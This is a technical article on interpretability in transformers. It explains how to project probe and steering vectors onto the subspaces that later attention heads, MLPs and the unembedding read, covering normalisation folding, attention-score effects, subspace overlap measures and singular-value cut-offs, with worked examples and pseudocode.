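# Projecting concept vectors onto the subspace that later transformer components read

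## Concept vectors, the residual stream and what it means to read a direction

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that researchers associate with a human concept, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. In a transformer, it is a list of several thousand numbers, one for each coordinate of the model's internal state at a single token. Each later component multiplies this state by a fixed matrix, so a direction that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on that component. Researchers can therefore split a concept vector into a piece that affects a given component and a piece that does not. The split helps them decide whether two vectors that look different also differ in their effect on the model, and work out why a vector that detects a concept fails to change it.

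### The residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding table assigns each token a vector of width $d$. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the update at layer $l$ of a present-day model as

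$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)),$$

where each row of $Z_l$ is the vector at one token position and Norm is a rescaling step. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token.

The running vector is the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It does no computing of its own, so a layer can influence a later one only by adding something that the later layer's input matrices read. Those matrices can be narrow, since a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can therefore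 write to separate subspaces and never interact. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

A reader is any later component that takes the residual stream as input: a head's query, key or value map, the input map of an MLP, or the unembedding. Its read matrix $W$ is the matrix it applies, and "reading" an activation $h$ means only computing $Wh$. The constant part of the normalisation step folds into $W$, but the step also divides by a measure of the activation's size, which varies from token to token. The examples below leave out that scalar.

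### Probe vectors and steering vectors

To get a probe vector, a researcher records activations at one layer for examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weight vector $w$ is the probe vector, and the classifier's score for a new activation $h$ is the dot product $w^\top h$.

A steering vector is a displacement, usually computed as the difference between the mean activations of two classes, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. In a typical version, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) averages activations at the answer token of multiple-choice prompts, then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs.

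A probe and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers in the same space, and people routinely use one as the other, but they are different kinds of object. A probe maps an activation to a number, whereas a steering vector moves an activation. The difference matters when someone transfers them from model A to model B, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. If a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ approximately maps A's activations to B's, a steering vector $\delta$ becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, but a probe $w$ becomes $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, which uses the transpose of the reverse map.

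They can also point in different directions within one model. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds the concept plus some noise, $c+n$, and the second holds the same noise alone, $n$. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta\mu = (1,0)$. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise and leaves exactly $c$. Used as a steering vector, this probe also lowers the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the concept. In general, the probe that best separates two classes of equal covariance is the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the activations. It is proportional to the mean difference only in special cases, such as when the activations within each class vary equally in all directions.

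In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They fitted both on true and false statements about which country a city is in. They then added each to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the models moved towards calling those statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, though the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 against 0.58).

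Part of that first gap probably comes from the set-up. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by its own probe's score, the push turned the average false statement into the average true one. This makes the push along the logistic direction shorter than the push along the mean difference, by a factor equal to the cosine between the two directions. Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem by choosing strengths so that every direction changes the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Across three models, the best probe for truthfulness still moved the answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the other concept they tested, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The best probes were much better detectors of both concepts. They scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with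 60–89% for the mean difference.

A probe vector can steer a model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds a correctness probe's weights to the residual stream and reports that the output responds. But success at probing does not imply success at steering, or the reverse. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) therefore lists two separate claims, that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a vector can modify it.

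### The linear algebra

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the mean difference $(1,0)$ and the probe $(1,-1)$ above, it is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

Suppose the model has a reader with a single row, $W = (1\;\;1)$, which adds the two coordinates. The row space of a matrix is the set of all weighted sums of its rows, here every multiple of $(1,1)$. The null space is the set of all vectors that the matrix maps to zero, here every multiple of $(1,-1)$. The perfect probe lies in this reader's null space, so adding any multiple of it to an activation doesn't change the reader's output, while adding the mean difference $(1,0)$ raises the output by 1.

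The row space and null space of a read matrix are perpendicular, and their dimensions add up to $d$, the dimension of the stream. A read matrix with fewer than $d$ rows therefore has a nonzero null space. For a single attention head, the null space contains most of the stream's dimensions.

Orthogonal projection onto a subspace replaces a vector with the nearest point in that subspace, leaving a remainder perpendicular to the subspace. Projecting $(1,0)$ onto the row space of $W$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ with remainder $(0.5, -0.5)$. The reader's output for the projected vector is $0.5+0.5 = 1$, the same as for the original, and its output for the remainder is zero. The method relies on the fact that, for every matrix and every vector, the projection onto the row space, called the read part, accounts for the vector's entire effect on $Wh$.

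Real read matrices rarely have such a clear-cut null space. With a small second row added, the reader has rows $(1,1)$ and $(0.01,-0.01)$. Its exact null space now contains only the zero vector, but the direction $(1,-1)$ still has almost no effect. The singular value decomposition (SVD) quantifies this by writing any matrix as $W = U S V^\top$. The columns of $V$ (the right singular vectors) are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns of $U$ are the perpendicular output directions they map to, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $W$ stretches each input direction. Here the right singular vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with singular value 1.41, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with singular value 0.014, so the second direction comes through a hundred times weaker than the first. Such weak directions make up the effective null space, and whoever does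 the split has to choose how small a singular value must be to count.

### Two steering vectors and one reader

The central example needs three dimensions. Take a reader that passes on the first two coordinates and drops the third,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and two steering vectors that differ only in the third, $u = (1,1,2)$ and $v = (1,1,-1)$. Their dot product is $1+1-2 = 0$, so their raw cosine, the cosine of the full vectors, is zero. By the usual standard they have nothing in common. But $Wu = Wv = (1,1)$. Whatever activation the model starts from, adding $u$ and adding $v$ give this reader the same input. The cosine of their read parts, the projected cosine, is 1.

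Raw cosine can also overstate how similarly two vectors affect a reader. The vectors $(1,0,10)$ and $(0,1,10)$ have a raw cosine of 0.99, but they push the same reader in perpendicular directions because it drops the large third component they share.

$u$ and $v$ are not interchangeable as probes, since $u$ scores 3 on the activation $(1,0,1)$ and $v$ scores 0. A probe is in effect another reader with a single-row matrix supplied by the researcher, and that row need not agree with the matrices inside the model. The equivalence of $u$ and $v$ also holds only for the reader in question. If another component reads the third coordinate and writes the result into the first two, $u$ and $v$ lead to different values in those two coordinates one layer later.

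### Which similarity to measure

Concept vectors can be compared whole or only by what a later component reads from them. The ordinary cosine compares whole vectors, and it has a weaker claim to be the default than its popularity suggests. Ignoring normalisation, one could transform the residual stream by any invertible matrix and undo the transformation inside every component without changing the model's behaviour. Both the ordinary and the projected cosine between two concept vectors would change, but two vectors that a component reads identically ($Wu = Wv$) would still be read identically. Park and colleagues proposed a different solution, a "causal inner product" under which measuring a concept and modifying it share one geometry. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the model's last layer.

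Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer evidence that raw cosines mislead in practice. For each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, they extracted one steering vector by difference in means and another as the direction of greatest variance. The raw cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but when classifiers scored the resulting text, the two vectors' scores differed by at most 0.27 standard deviations for every trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to a large null space in the map from activations to logits.

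That explanation is plausible, but the paper has not shown it. It estimated the null space from the spread of the activations, not from the map itself, and the logits did change. For truthfulness on one model, an extra perpendicular vector shifted them by 118 units, slightly more than the 113 that the steering vector alone produced. Two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect on the classifiers.

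The choice of similarity measure matters when comparing two concept vectors. Different extraction methods can give different vectors for the same concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines between logistic-regression and mean-difference directions of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion on two models, but only 0.80 for honesty on one of them. A single method can also give different vectors when it is applied to different subsets of the same data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), retraining a probe this way gave a median cosine of 0.82 for the least similar pair on one model, against 0.99 for the mean difference. The raw cosine does not indicate whether the vectors differ in directions that any later component reads.

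The direction found for a concept can also depend on the dataset and the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction and the negated statements separate along the opposite direction. The two directions are perpendicular in later layers and align in layers after that.

The other case is a probe that predicts well but steers badly. In the simplest example, two coordinates always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but editing that coordinate has no effect. More generally, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that when an edit moves activations outside the range of variation that natural prompts produce, no statistic computed from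 observed activations and outputs can determine the edit's effect.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a least-squares probe for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then swapped the activation's component along the probe direction from one person to another. The error in the model's predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the direction of a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1. The first probe also predicted poorly on held-out people, so overfitting was part of the problem. In a toy transformer, though, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data ten times better than the penalised one, and intervening along its direction still had no effect.

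These failures have at least two possible causes. Later components may ignore the direction, or the push may have been too small. On Llama, the activations vary so little along the unpenalised probe's direction that a typical swap moved them about a thirteenth as far as a swap along the penalised one. Splitting the probe vector tests the first possibility, because the fraction of a vector that a later component reads does not depend on the vector's length. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) already gives an explanation of the first kind for concepts that are present in the stream but do not respond to steering, which is that the directions separating them do not align with the unembedding.

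## Choosing the readers and writing down what each one reads

Splitting a concept vector requires a specific read matrix, so the first step is to write out the matrix for each reader. There are three per attention head, one or two per MLP, and one for the unembedding. These matrices differ greatly in how much of the residual stream they read. A single MLP can read all of it, in which case an exact split leaves the concept vector unchanged.

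### The read matrices

An attention head of width $d_h$ has a query map $W_Q$, a key map $W_K$ and a value map $W_V$, each with $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns. The head compares the query at one token position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to set its attention weights. It then averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ writes the result to the stream. $W_O$ acts on the head's internal vector, not the stream, so it is not a read matrix.

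The input map $W_I$ of an ordinary MLP has one row per neuron. Many recent models use a gated MLP with two input maps. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, describes the version in LLaMA-2, which computes

$$W_2\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_1 h)\odot W_3 h\big),$$

where Swish is a smooth activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Both $W_1$ and $W_3$ read the stream, so the MLP's read matrix is the two stacked on top of each other. The unembedding $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token.

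The MLP applies its activation function only after $W$, so a vector that $W$ sends to zero has no effect on the MLP. The converse is false, because a vector can change $W_3h$ a lot and still have no effect if the gate is closed for the neurons it changes.

Cancedda treats activations as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right, so the matrices are the transposes of the ones above and the read subspace is their column space. Mixing up the two conventions causes an error for a single head, because the vectors have the wrong width, but with a square matrix the code runs and returns the wrong subspace.

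### Folding in the normalisation

Each reader receives a normalised copy of the stream. The simpler of the two common normalisations, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, $\mathrm{rms}(h)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If $D_\gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the matrix stored in the model's files, then

$$W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\,W_{\mathrm{in}}D_\gamma\,h .$$

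The read matrix is therefore $W = W_{\mathrm{in}}D_\gamma$, the stored matrix with each column multiplied by its gain. The gains can change which vectors count as unread. For example, the stored row $(1\;\;1)$ sends $(1,-1)$ to zero, but with gains of 3 and 1 the read matrix is $(3\;\;1)$, which sends the same vector to 2.

LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling and adds a learned bias $\beta$ at the end. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists these as the two steps that RMSNorm drops. Subtracting the mean is itself a matrix multiplication, by

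$$C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. The coordinates of $Ch$ always sum to zero, so $Ch$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) uses this to show that the step is an orthogonal projection, and *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) adds that its null space consists of the multiples of $\mathbf{1}$ and nothing else. The read matrix becomes $W = W_{\mathrm{in}}D_\gamma C$, and the bias contributes only a constant. In practice, one multiplies the columns by the gains and then subtracts from each row its own mean. The row $(3\;\;1)$ above becomes $(1\;\;{-1})$.

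So no reader in a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2 responds to a vector whose coordinates are all equal, but readers in an RMSNorm model such as LLaMA-2 can respond to it.

The gains differ between normalisation steps, so each reader needs its own set. The software may already have folded them into the weights, depending on its version. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes how this changed in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library. The original loader folded the normalisation into the weights by default. In April 2026, version 3 added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, and version 4 removed the old loader in September 2026. A script that assumes folded weights can now produce the wrong read subspace.

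The divisor $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ stays outside $W$, and it depends on every direction in the stream, including those the reader does not read. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that information in separate subspaces therefore interferes through the shared divisor. Suppose an RMSNorm model has an activation of length $r$, and someone adds a perpendicular, unread vector of length $s$. The reader's input keeps its direction, but its length is multiplied by $r/\sqrt{r^2+s^2}$. This factor is 0.89 when $s = r/2$ and 0.71 when $s = r$.

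Menary and colleagues tested how much such changes matter in models they trained to add numbers. When they perturbed the lengths of the vectors inside attention by up to 10%, a head's attention jumped to a different token about 1% of the time. This effect is small, but strong steering can shrink the input by more than 10%, and addition models may not be a good guide to language models. Elhage and colleagues noted another difficulty with the divisor. Each normalisation step has its own, so effects that pass through different layers are hard to compare in size.

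### How many dimensions each reader can cover

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of width 768. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads of width 64 and an MLP with 3,072 neurons, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of its row space, so it can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

| Reader in GPT-2 small | Size of read matrix | Most dimensions it can read |
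|---|---|---|
| One head's query, key or value map | 64 × 768 | 64 |
| The 12 value maps of one layer, stacked | 768 × 768 | 767 |
| One MLP's input map | 3,072 × 768 | 767 |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | 767 |

The stored matrices in the last three rows could have rank 768, but LayerNorm removes the all-ones direction. A single head's value map ignores at least 704 dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the stored query, key and value matrices in all 144 heads have the full rank of 64, although a few singular values are close to zero.

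These counts mean that projecting a concept vector onto the subspace read by all later components together normally returns it almost or exactly unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 rows of a single later MLP are normally enough to span the whole stream except the all-ones direction. They would span less only if they all lay in fewer than 767 dimensions, and nothing in training makes that likely. In an RMSNorm model, the projection doesn't remove even the all-ones direction. The large null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath proposed to explain their steering results would therefore have to be an effective null space, or arise because later layers cancel the added vector.

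A split removes something substantial only if the researcher chooses a particular reader with few rows or sets a cut-off that discards the directions a reader amplifies weakly. Choosing a particular reader makes sense when there is already evidence that a certain head matters for the behaviour, but the result then applies only to that reader. Cancedda found that attention heads in LLaMA-2 depend on signals in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, so a split against the unembedding would discard signals the heads use.

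Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one key map and one value map while keeping separate query maps, so a layer's value maps together read fewer dimensions. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has a stream of width 8,192 and 64 heads per layer, but only 8 key maps and 8 value maps. Each map has 128 rows, so all the value maps in a layer together read at most 1,024 dimensions, an eighth of the stream, which leaves the value side of the entire layer with a large exact null space. The 64 query maps together still have 8,192 rows and can read the whole stream. A split against one value map gives the same result for all eight heads that share it, so those eight results are not independent evidence.

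### Attention scores depend on two activations

The value map acts on one activation at a time, so the split applies to it directly. Queries and keys matter only in combination. Leaving out biases and the normalising divisor, the score that a head computes between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Qh_i)^\top(W_Kh_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

This score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. A softmax then turns the scores for position $i$ into positive attention weights that sum to 1.

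Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ enters the score, so the two matrices have no fixed scale of their own. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying $W_Q$ by $P^\top$ and $W_K$ by $P^{-1}$, for any invertible $P$, leaves every score unchanged. The row spaces also stay the same, so the exact split doesn't depend on $P$. But the length of $W_Qv$ and the singular values of $W_Q$ do depend on it, and a suitable $P$ can make a strongly amplified direction look weak. The singular values of the product are therefore a safer basis for a cut-off than those of $W_Q$ alone.

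What the query side reads also depends on the text. Suppose someone adds $v$ to the activation at position $i$ while the keys $k_j = W_Kh_j$ stay fixed. The score for position $j$ changes in proportion to $(W_Qv)^\top k_j$. A softmax gives the same output if one adds the same number to all its inputs, so only the differences between these changes matter. For a single query position, the effective read matrix therefore has the rows

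$$(k_j-k_1)^\top W_Q .$$

A token in position $n$ can attend to at most $n$ positions, so there are at most $n-1$ such rows. The tenth token's query reads at most nine dimensions, and the first token's query reads none, because that token can attend only to itself. So a vector that lies entirely in the row space of $W_Q$ can have no effect through the query on one prompt and a large effect on another.

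The softmax also makes some changes to the keys irrelevant. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that the key bias, a constant vector that some models add to every key, has no effect on attention, because it shifts all of a query's scores equally. They then overwrote the key biases in two sizes each of the language models RoBERTa and BART, using random numbers between −5 and 5 in one test. The final activations changed by at most about 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. Accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%, but it fell to 70.1% when they overwrote the query biases in the same way. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the same key-bias result for any head with a softmax.

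The consequence for steering is a derivation from these facts, not an experimental finding. Suppose the steering adds the same vector $v$ at every position, the model has no rotary position embeddings, and the normalising divisor is the same everywhere. With $q_i = W_Qh_i$, the new score (times $\sqrt{d_h}$) is

$$q_i^\top k_j + q_i^\top W_Kv + (W_Qv)^\top k_j + (W_Qv)^\top W_Kv .$$

The second and fourth terms don't contain $j$, so they shift all the scores for position $i$ equally and the softmax cancels them. The third term varies from key to key, so it can change the attention pattern. $v$ therefore affects the pattern only through the query map, as a query bias would. On the value side, every value moves by $W_Vv$. Since the attention weights add up to 1, this moves the head's output by $W_OW_Vv$, in addition to the effect of any change in the pattern. If the query and value maps both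 send $v$ to zero, $v$ has no effect on the head, however strongly the key map reads it.

Real models often break these assumptions. With unequal divisors $r_j$, the second term becomes proportional to $q_i^\top W_Kv/r_j$, which varies with $j$. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Cancedda found that an early MLP adds a vector with a very large norm to the first token's activation, and that many heads then direct surplus attention to this token. A large divisor there would greatly reduce the shift in the first token's score, so adding $v$ at every position could move attention between that token and the rest.

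Rotary embeddings, which LLaMA-2 uses and GPT-2 does not, rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. This puts a rotation $R_{j-i}$ between the query and key in every term, so the second and fourth terms also depend on $j$ and no longer cancel. The fourth becomes $(W_Qv)^\top R_{j-i}W_Kv$, which favors certain distances regardless of the text. At a fixed divisor, it quadruples if the steering strength doubles. Steering at only some positions also breaks the cancellation, because the keys at the other positions don't shift.

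### How far two heads read the same directions

If two heads read nearly the same subspace, a split against one will also serve for the other. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure this with the projection kernel. It uses the principal angles between two subspaces of dimension $m$. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines,

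$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^m \cos^2\theta_i = \mathrm{tr}(PP'),$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. If the subspaces share three axes and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 3. Divided by $m$, it gives the average fraction of squared length that a vector from one subspace keeps after projection onto the other.

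For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream, the expected overlap is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared maps of the same type (query, key, value or output) in the actual model and found a mean of 7.7 after folding. A typical vector from one head's subspace thus keeps about 12% of its squared length when projected onto another's, against 8% by chance. Some pairs overlap far more, but in general you can infer little about how a vector splits against one head from how it splits against another.

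The usual alternative is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced to measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. It multiplies the matrices of the two heads and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the factors:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W'W\rVert_F}{\lVert W'\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the later head's queries, for example, $W = W_OW_V$ comes from the earlier head and $W' = W_K^\top W_Q$ from the later one. The score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate it. The projection kernel counts every direction in the subspace equally.

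To compare the projection kernel with the composition score, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles in a task where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They ranked pairs of heads by the overlap between the earlier head's output and the later head's query, key or value map, then checked how well the ranking picked out the 36. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since a quarter of the heads have known roles, a random ranking would score near 0.25. For value maps, however, the kernel scored 0.289, while two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428.

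The kernel's clearer advantage is its stability. Folding in the normalisation doesn't change what the model computes, yet it replaced 44 of the 60 top-ranked pairs under the composition score and only 3 of the 60 under the projection kernel. The kernel also matches the exact split, because both treat every direction in the row space equally. They share a weakness for the same reason, since a direction with a tiny singular value counts as much as the strongest one. Anyone who splits with a cut-off should compute the kernel on the reduced subspaces.

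### Features that a reader decodes linearly

These counts describe what a reader could pick up, not whether a concept is present. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture partly determines whether it is. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem states that any feature a transformer decodes through a linear map must lie in one subspace shared by all contexts that express the feature.

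The theorem assumes that layers add their outputs to the stream, that all positions share the same parameters, and that the value-and-output path of attention and the unembedding act as linear maps. It covers features that occur in more than one context and that some fixed weighted sum of the map's outputs recovers every time. In symbols, for a feature $f$ and a context $c$ with activation $h(c)$, there is a vector $\phi$ such that

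$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $g$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. The left side equals $w_f^\top h(c)$ with $w_f = W^\top\phi$. Two contexts with the same feature value can differ in any direction perpendicular to $w_f$, but they must agree along $w_f$. That is essentially the whole proof.

The vector $w_f$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, so it lies in the read subspace. If a reader decodes a concept linearly, that subspace therefore contains a perfect probe for the concept. A probe trained on data may not find it, since other probes may classify the same examples equally well. The mean difference may also lie partly outside the read subspace, because the two classes may differ in directions that $W$ ignores.

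The theorem also assumes most of what it concludes, because its premise is that one fixed weighted sum recovers the feature in every context. Whether real concepts meet that condition is an empirical question. The set-up leaves out the final normalisation, whose divisor changes with the context.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the linear unembedding by replacing it with an MLP in a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in the circular pattern known from earlier work on such tasks, and the probe succeeded. A model with a nonlinear reader can therefore learn a linear representation, but it does not have to.

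Every MLP in a language model is a nonlinear reader in this sense, and Saurez and colleagues also caution that the theorem may not hold for features that act through attention scores. The theorem therefore supports splitting against value maps and the unembedding more than against the other readers. An MLP could use a concept that no single direction represents, and a split against $W_I$ would then describe the chosen vector but not how the MLP uses the concept.

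## Splitting a vector into a read part and an unread part

Given the read matrix, splitting a vector takes a few lines of code. The result depends mostly on how weakly a direction must be read to count as unread, and on which coordinates the vector is in.

### The procedure

1. Build the read matrix $W$ for one reader, with the gains folded in and, in a LayerNorm model, the rows centred.
2. Compute the SVD, $W = USV^\top$, with the singular values in descending order.
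3. Choose $r$, the number of directions to keep, and let $V_r$ be the first $r$ columns of $V$.
4. Form the projection matrix $P = V_rV_r^\top$.
5. Compute the read part $Pv$ and the unread part $(I-P)v$.
6. Compute the read share, $\lVert Pv\rVert^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$.

```
split(W_in, gain, v, r, layernorm):
    W = W_in * gain                  # scales column j by gain[j]
    if layernorm:
        W = W - row_means(W)
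    U, S, Vt = svd(W)                # S in descending order
    V = transpose(first r rows of Vt)
    c = transpose(V) · v             # r coefficients
    read   = V · c
    unread = v - read
    share  = (c · c) / (v · v)
    return read, unread, share, S
```

The code never builds $P$, because multiplying the vector by $V_r^\top$ and then by $V_r$ gives the same result with less memory. If $r$ equals the rank of $W$, then $W$ times the unread part should be zero up to rounding. Checking this is a quick test for swapped rows and columns.

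For a matrix as tall as the unembedding, finding the right singular vectors as eigenvectors of the $d\times d$ matrix $W^\top W$ takes less computation than a direct singular value decomposition. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Squaring loses precision, and in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding error hides singular values below a few ten-thousandths of the largest, so a search for weak directions needs 64-bit arithmetic.

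Some published measures use lengths instead of squared lengths. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, divide the length of the unread part by the length of the whole vector. Cancedda divides it by the length of the read part. A vector with a squared read share of 0.64 scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. With squared lengths, the read and unread shares add up to 1.

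### Where to set the cut-off

A single head's value map usually needs no cut-off. An MLP or the unembedding can read the whole residual stream, so the choice of $r$ determines which part of the vector counts as read.

One option is to discard a fixed fraction of the dimensions. Cancedda sorts the unembedding's singular vectors into 20 equal bands and treats the 5% with the smallest singular values as a separate subspace. For LLaMA-2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues take the weakest 40 of 4,096 directions, about 1%. A fixed fraction makes results easy to compare across models, but it sets the cutoff regardless of whether the singular values change there. In LLaMA-2 they decline only at the very end of the unembedding's spectrum, so a much earlier cutoff would separate directions that the matrix amplifies about equally.

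A relative threshold keeps every direction whose singular value exceeds some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest. Venkatesh and Kurapath define effective rank this way and suggest $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A weakness of this rule is that a single outlier can set the threshold for all other directions. Cancedda found such an outlier in LLaMA-2's unembedding, along a direction that mostly tracks how common each token is.

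The threshold must at least be relative. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured effective rank by counting singular values above an absolute 0.01, so multiplying the matrix by ten could have changed the count. They also applied the threshold to the covariance of activations from 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, the covariance has rank at most 199, so at least 95% of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B would have counted as null regardless of how the model used them. They report null fractions of 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen2.5-3B, but their own ranks of 57 and 139 imply 98.6% and 93.2%.

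The third rule is to look for a gap in the spectrum. Stolfo and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small, where the unembedding's singular values drop sharply towards zero around the 755th of 768, and they treated the last 12 directions as the effective null space. A gap is the best reason to cut at a particular place, but many matrices don't have one. Whether a gap exists may also depend on how the model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of the small open model Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, a training method that randomly sets parts of the activations to zero. The dropout version generally had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for roughly the ten smallest.

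An invented reader with ten dimensions shows how much the rule matters. The middle row below gives the percentage of a vector's squared length along each right singular vector. The last row gives the running total from the left, which is the read share for each choice of $r$.

| Direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
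| % of squared length | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Read share (%) if $r$ stops here | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 92 | 100 |

A threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps five directions and gives a read share of 30%. Cutting at the gap between the singular values 1 and 0.1, or setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$, keeps seven and gives 60%. Discarding the weakest tenth gives 92%. If the first singular value were 8 instead of 20, the threshold of 0.1 would also keep seven directions, and the share would rise from 30% to 60% even though the reader's effect on the other nine directions would not change.

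One can avoid the cut-off altogether by weighting each direction by its squared singular value. If $c_i$ is the component of $v$ along the $i$-th right singular vector, then

$$\lVert Wv\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2c_i^2 .$$

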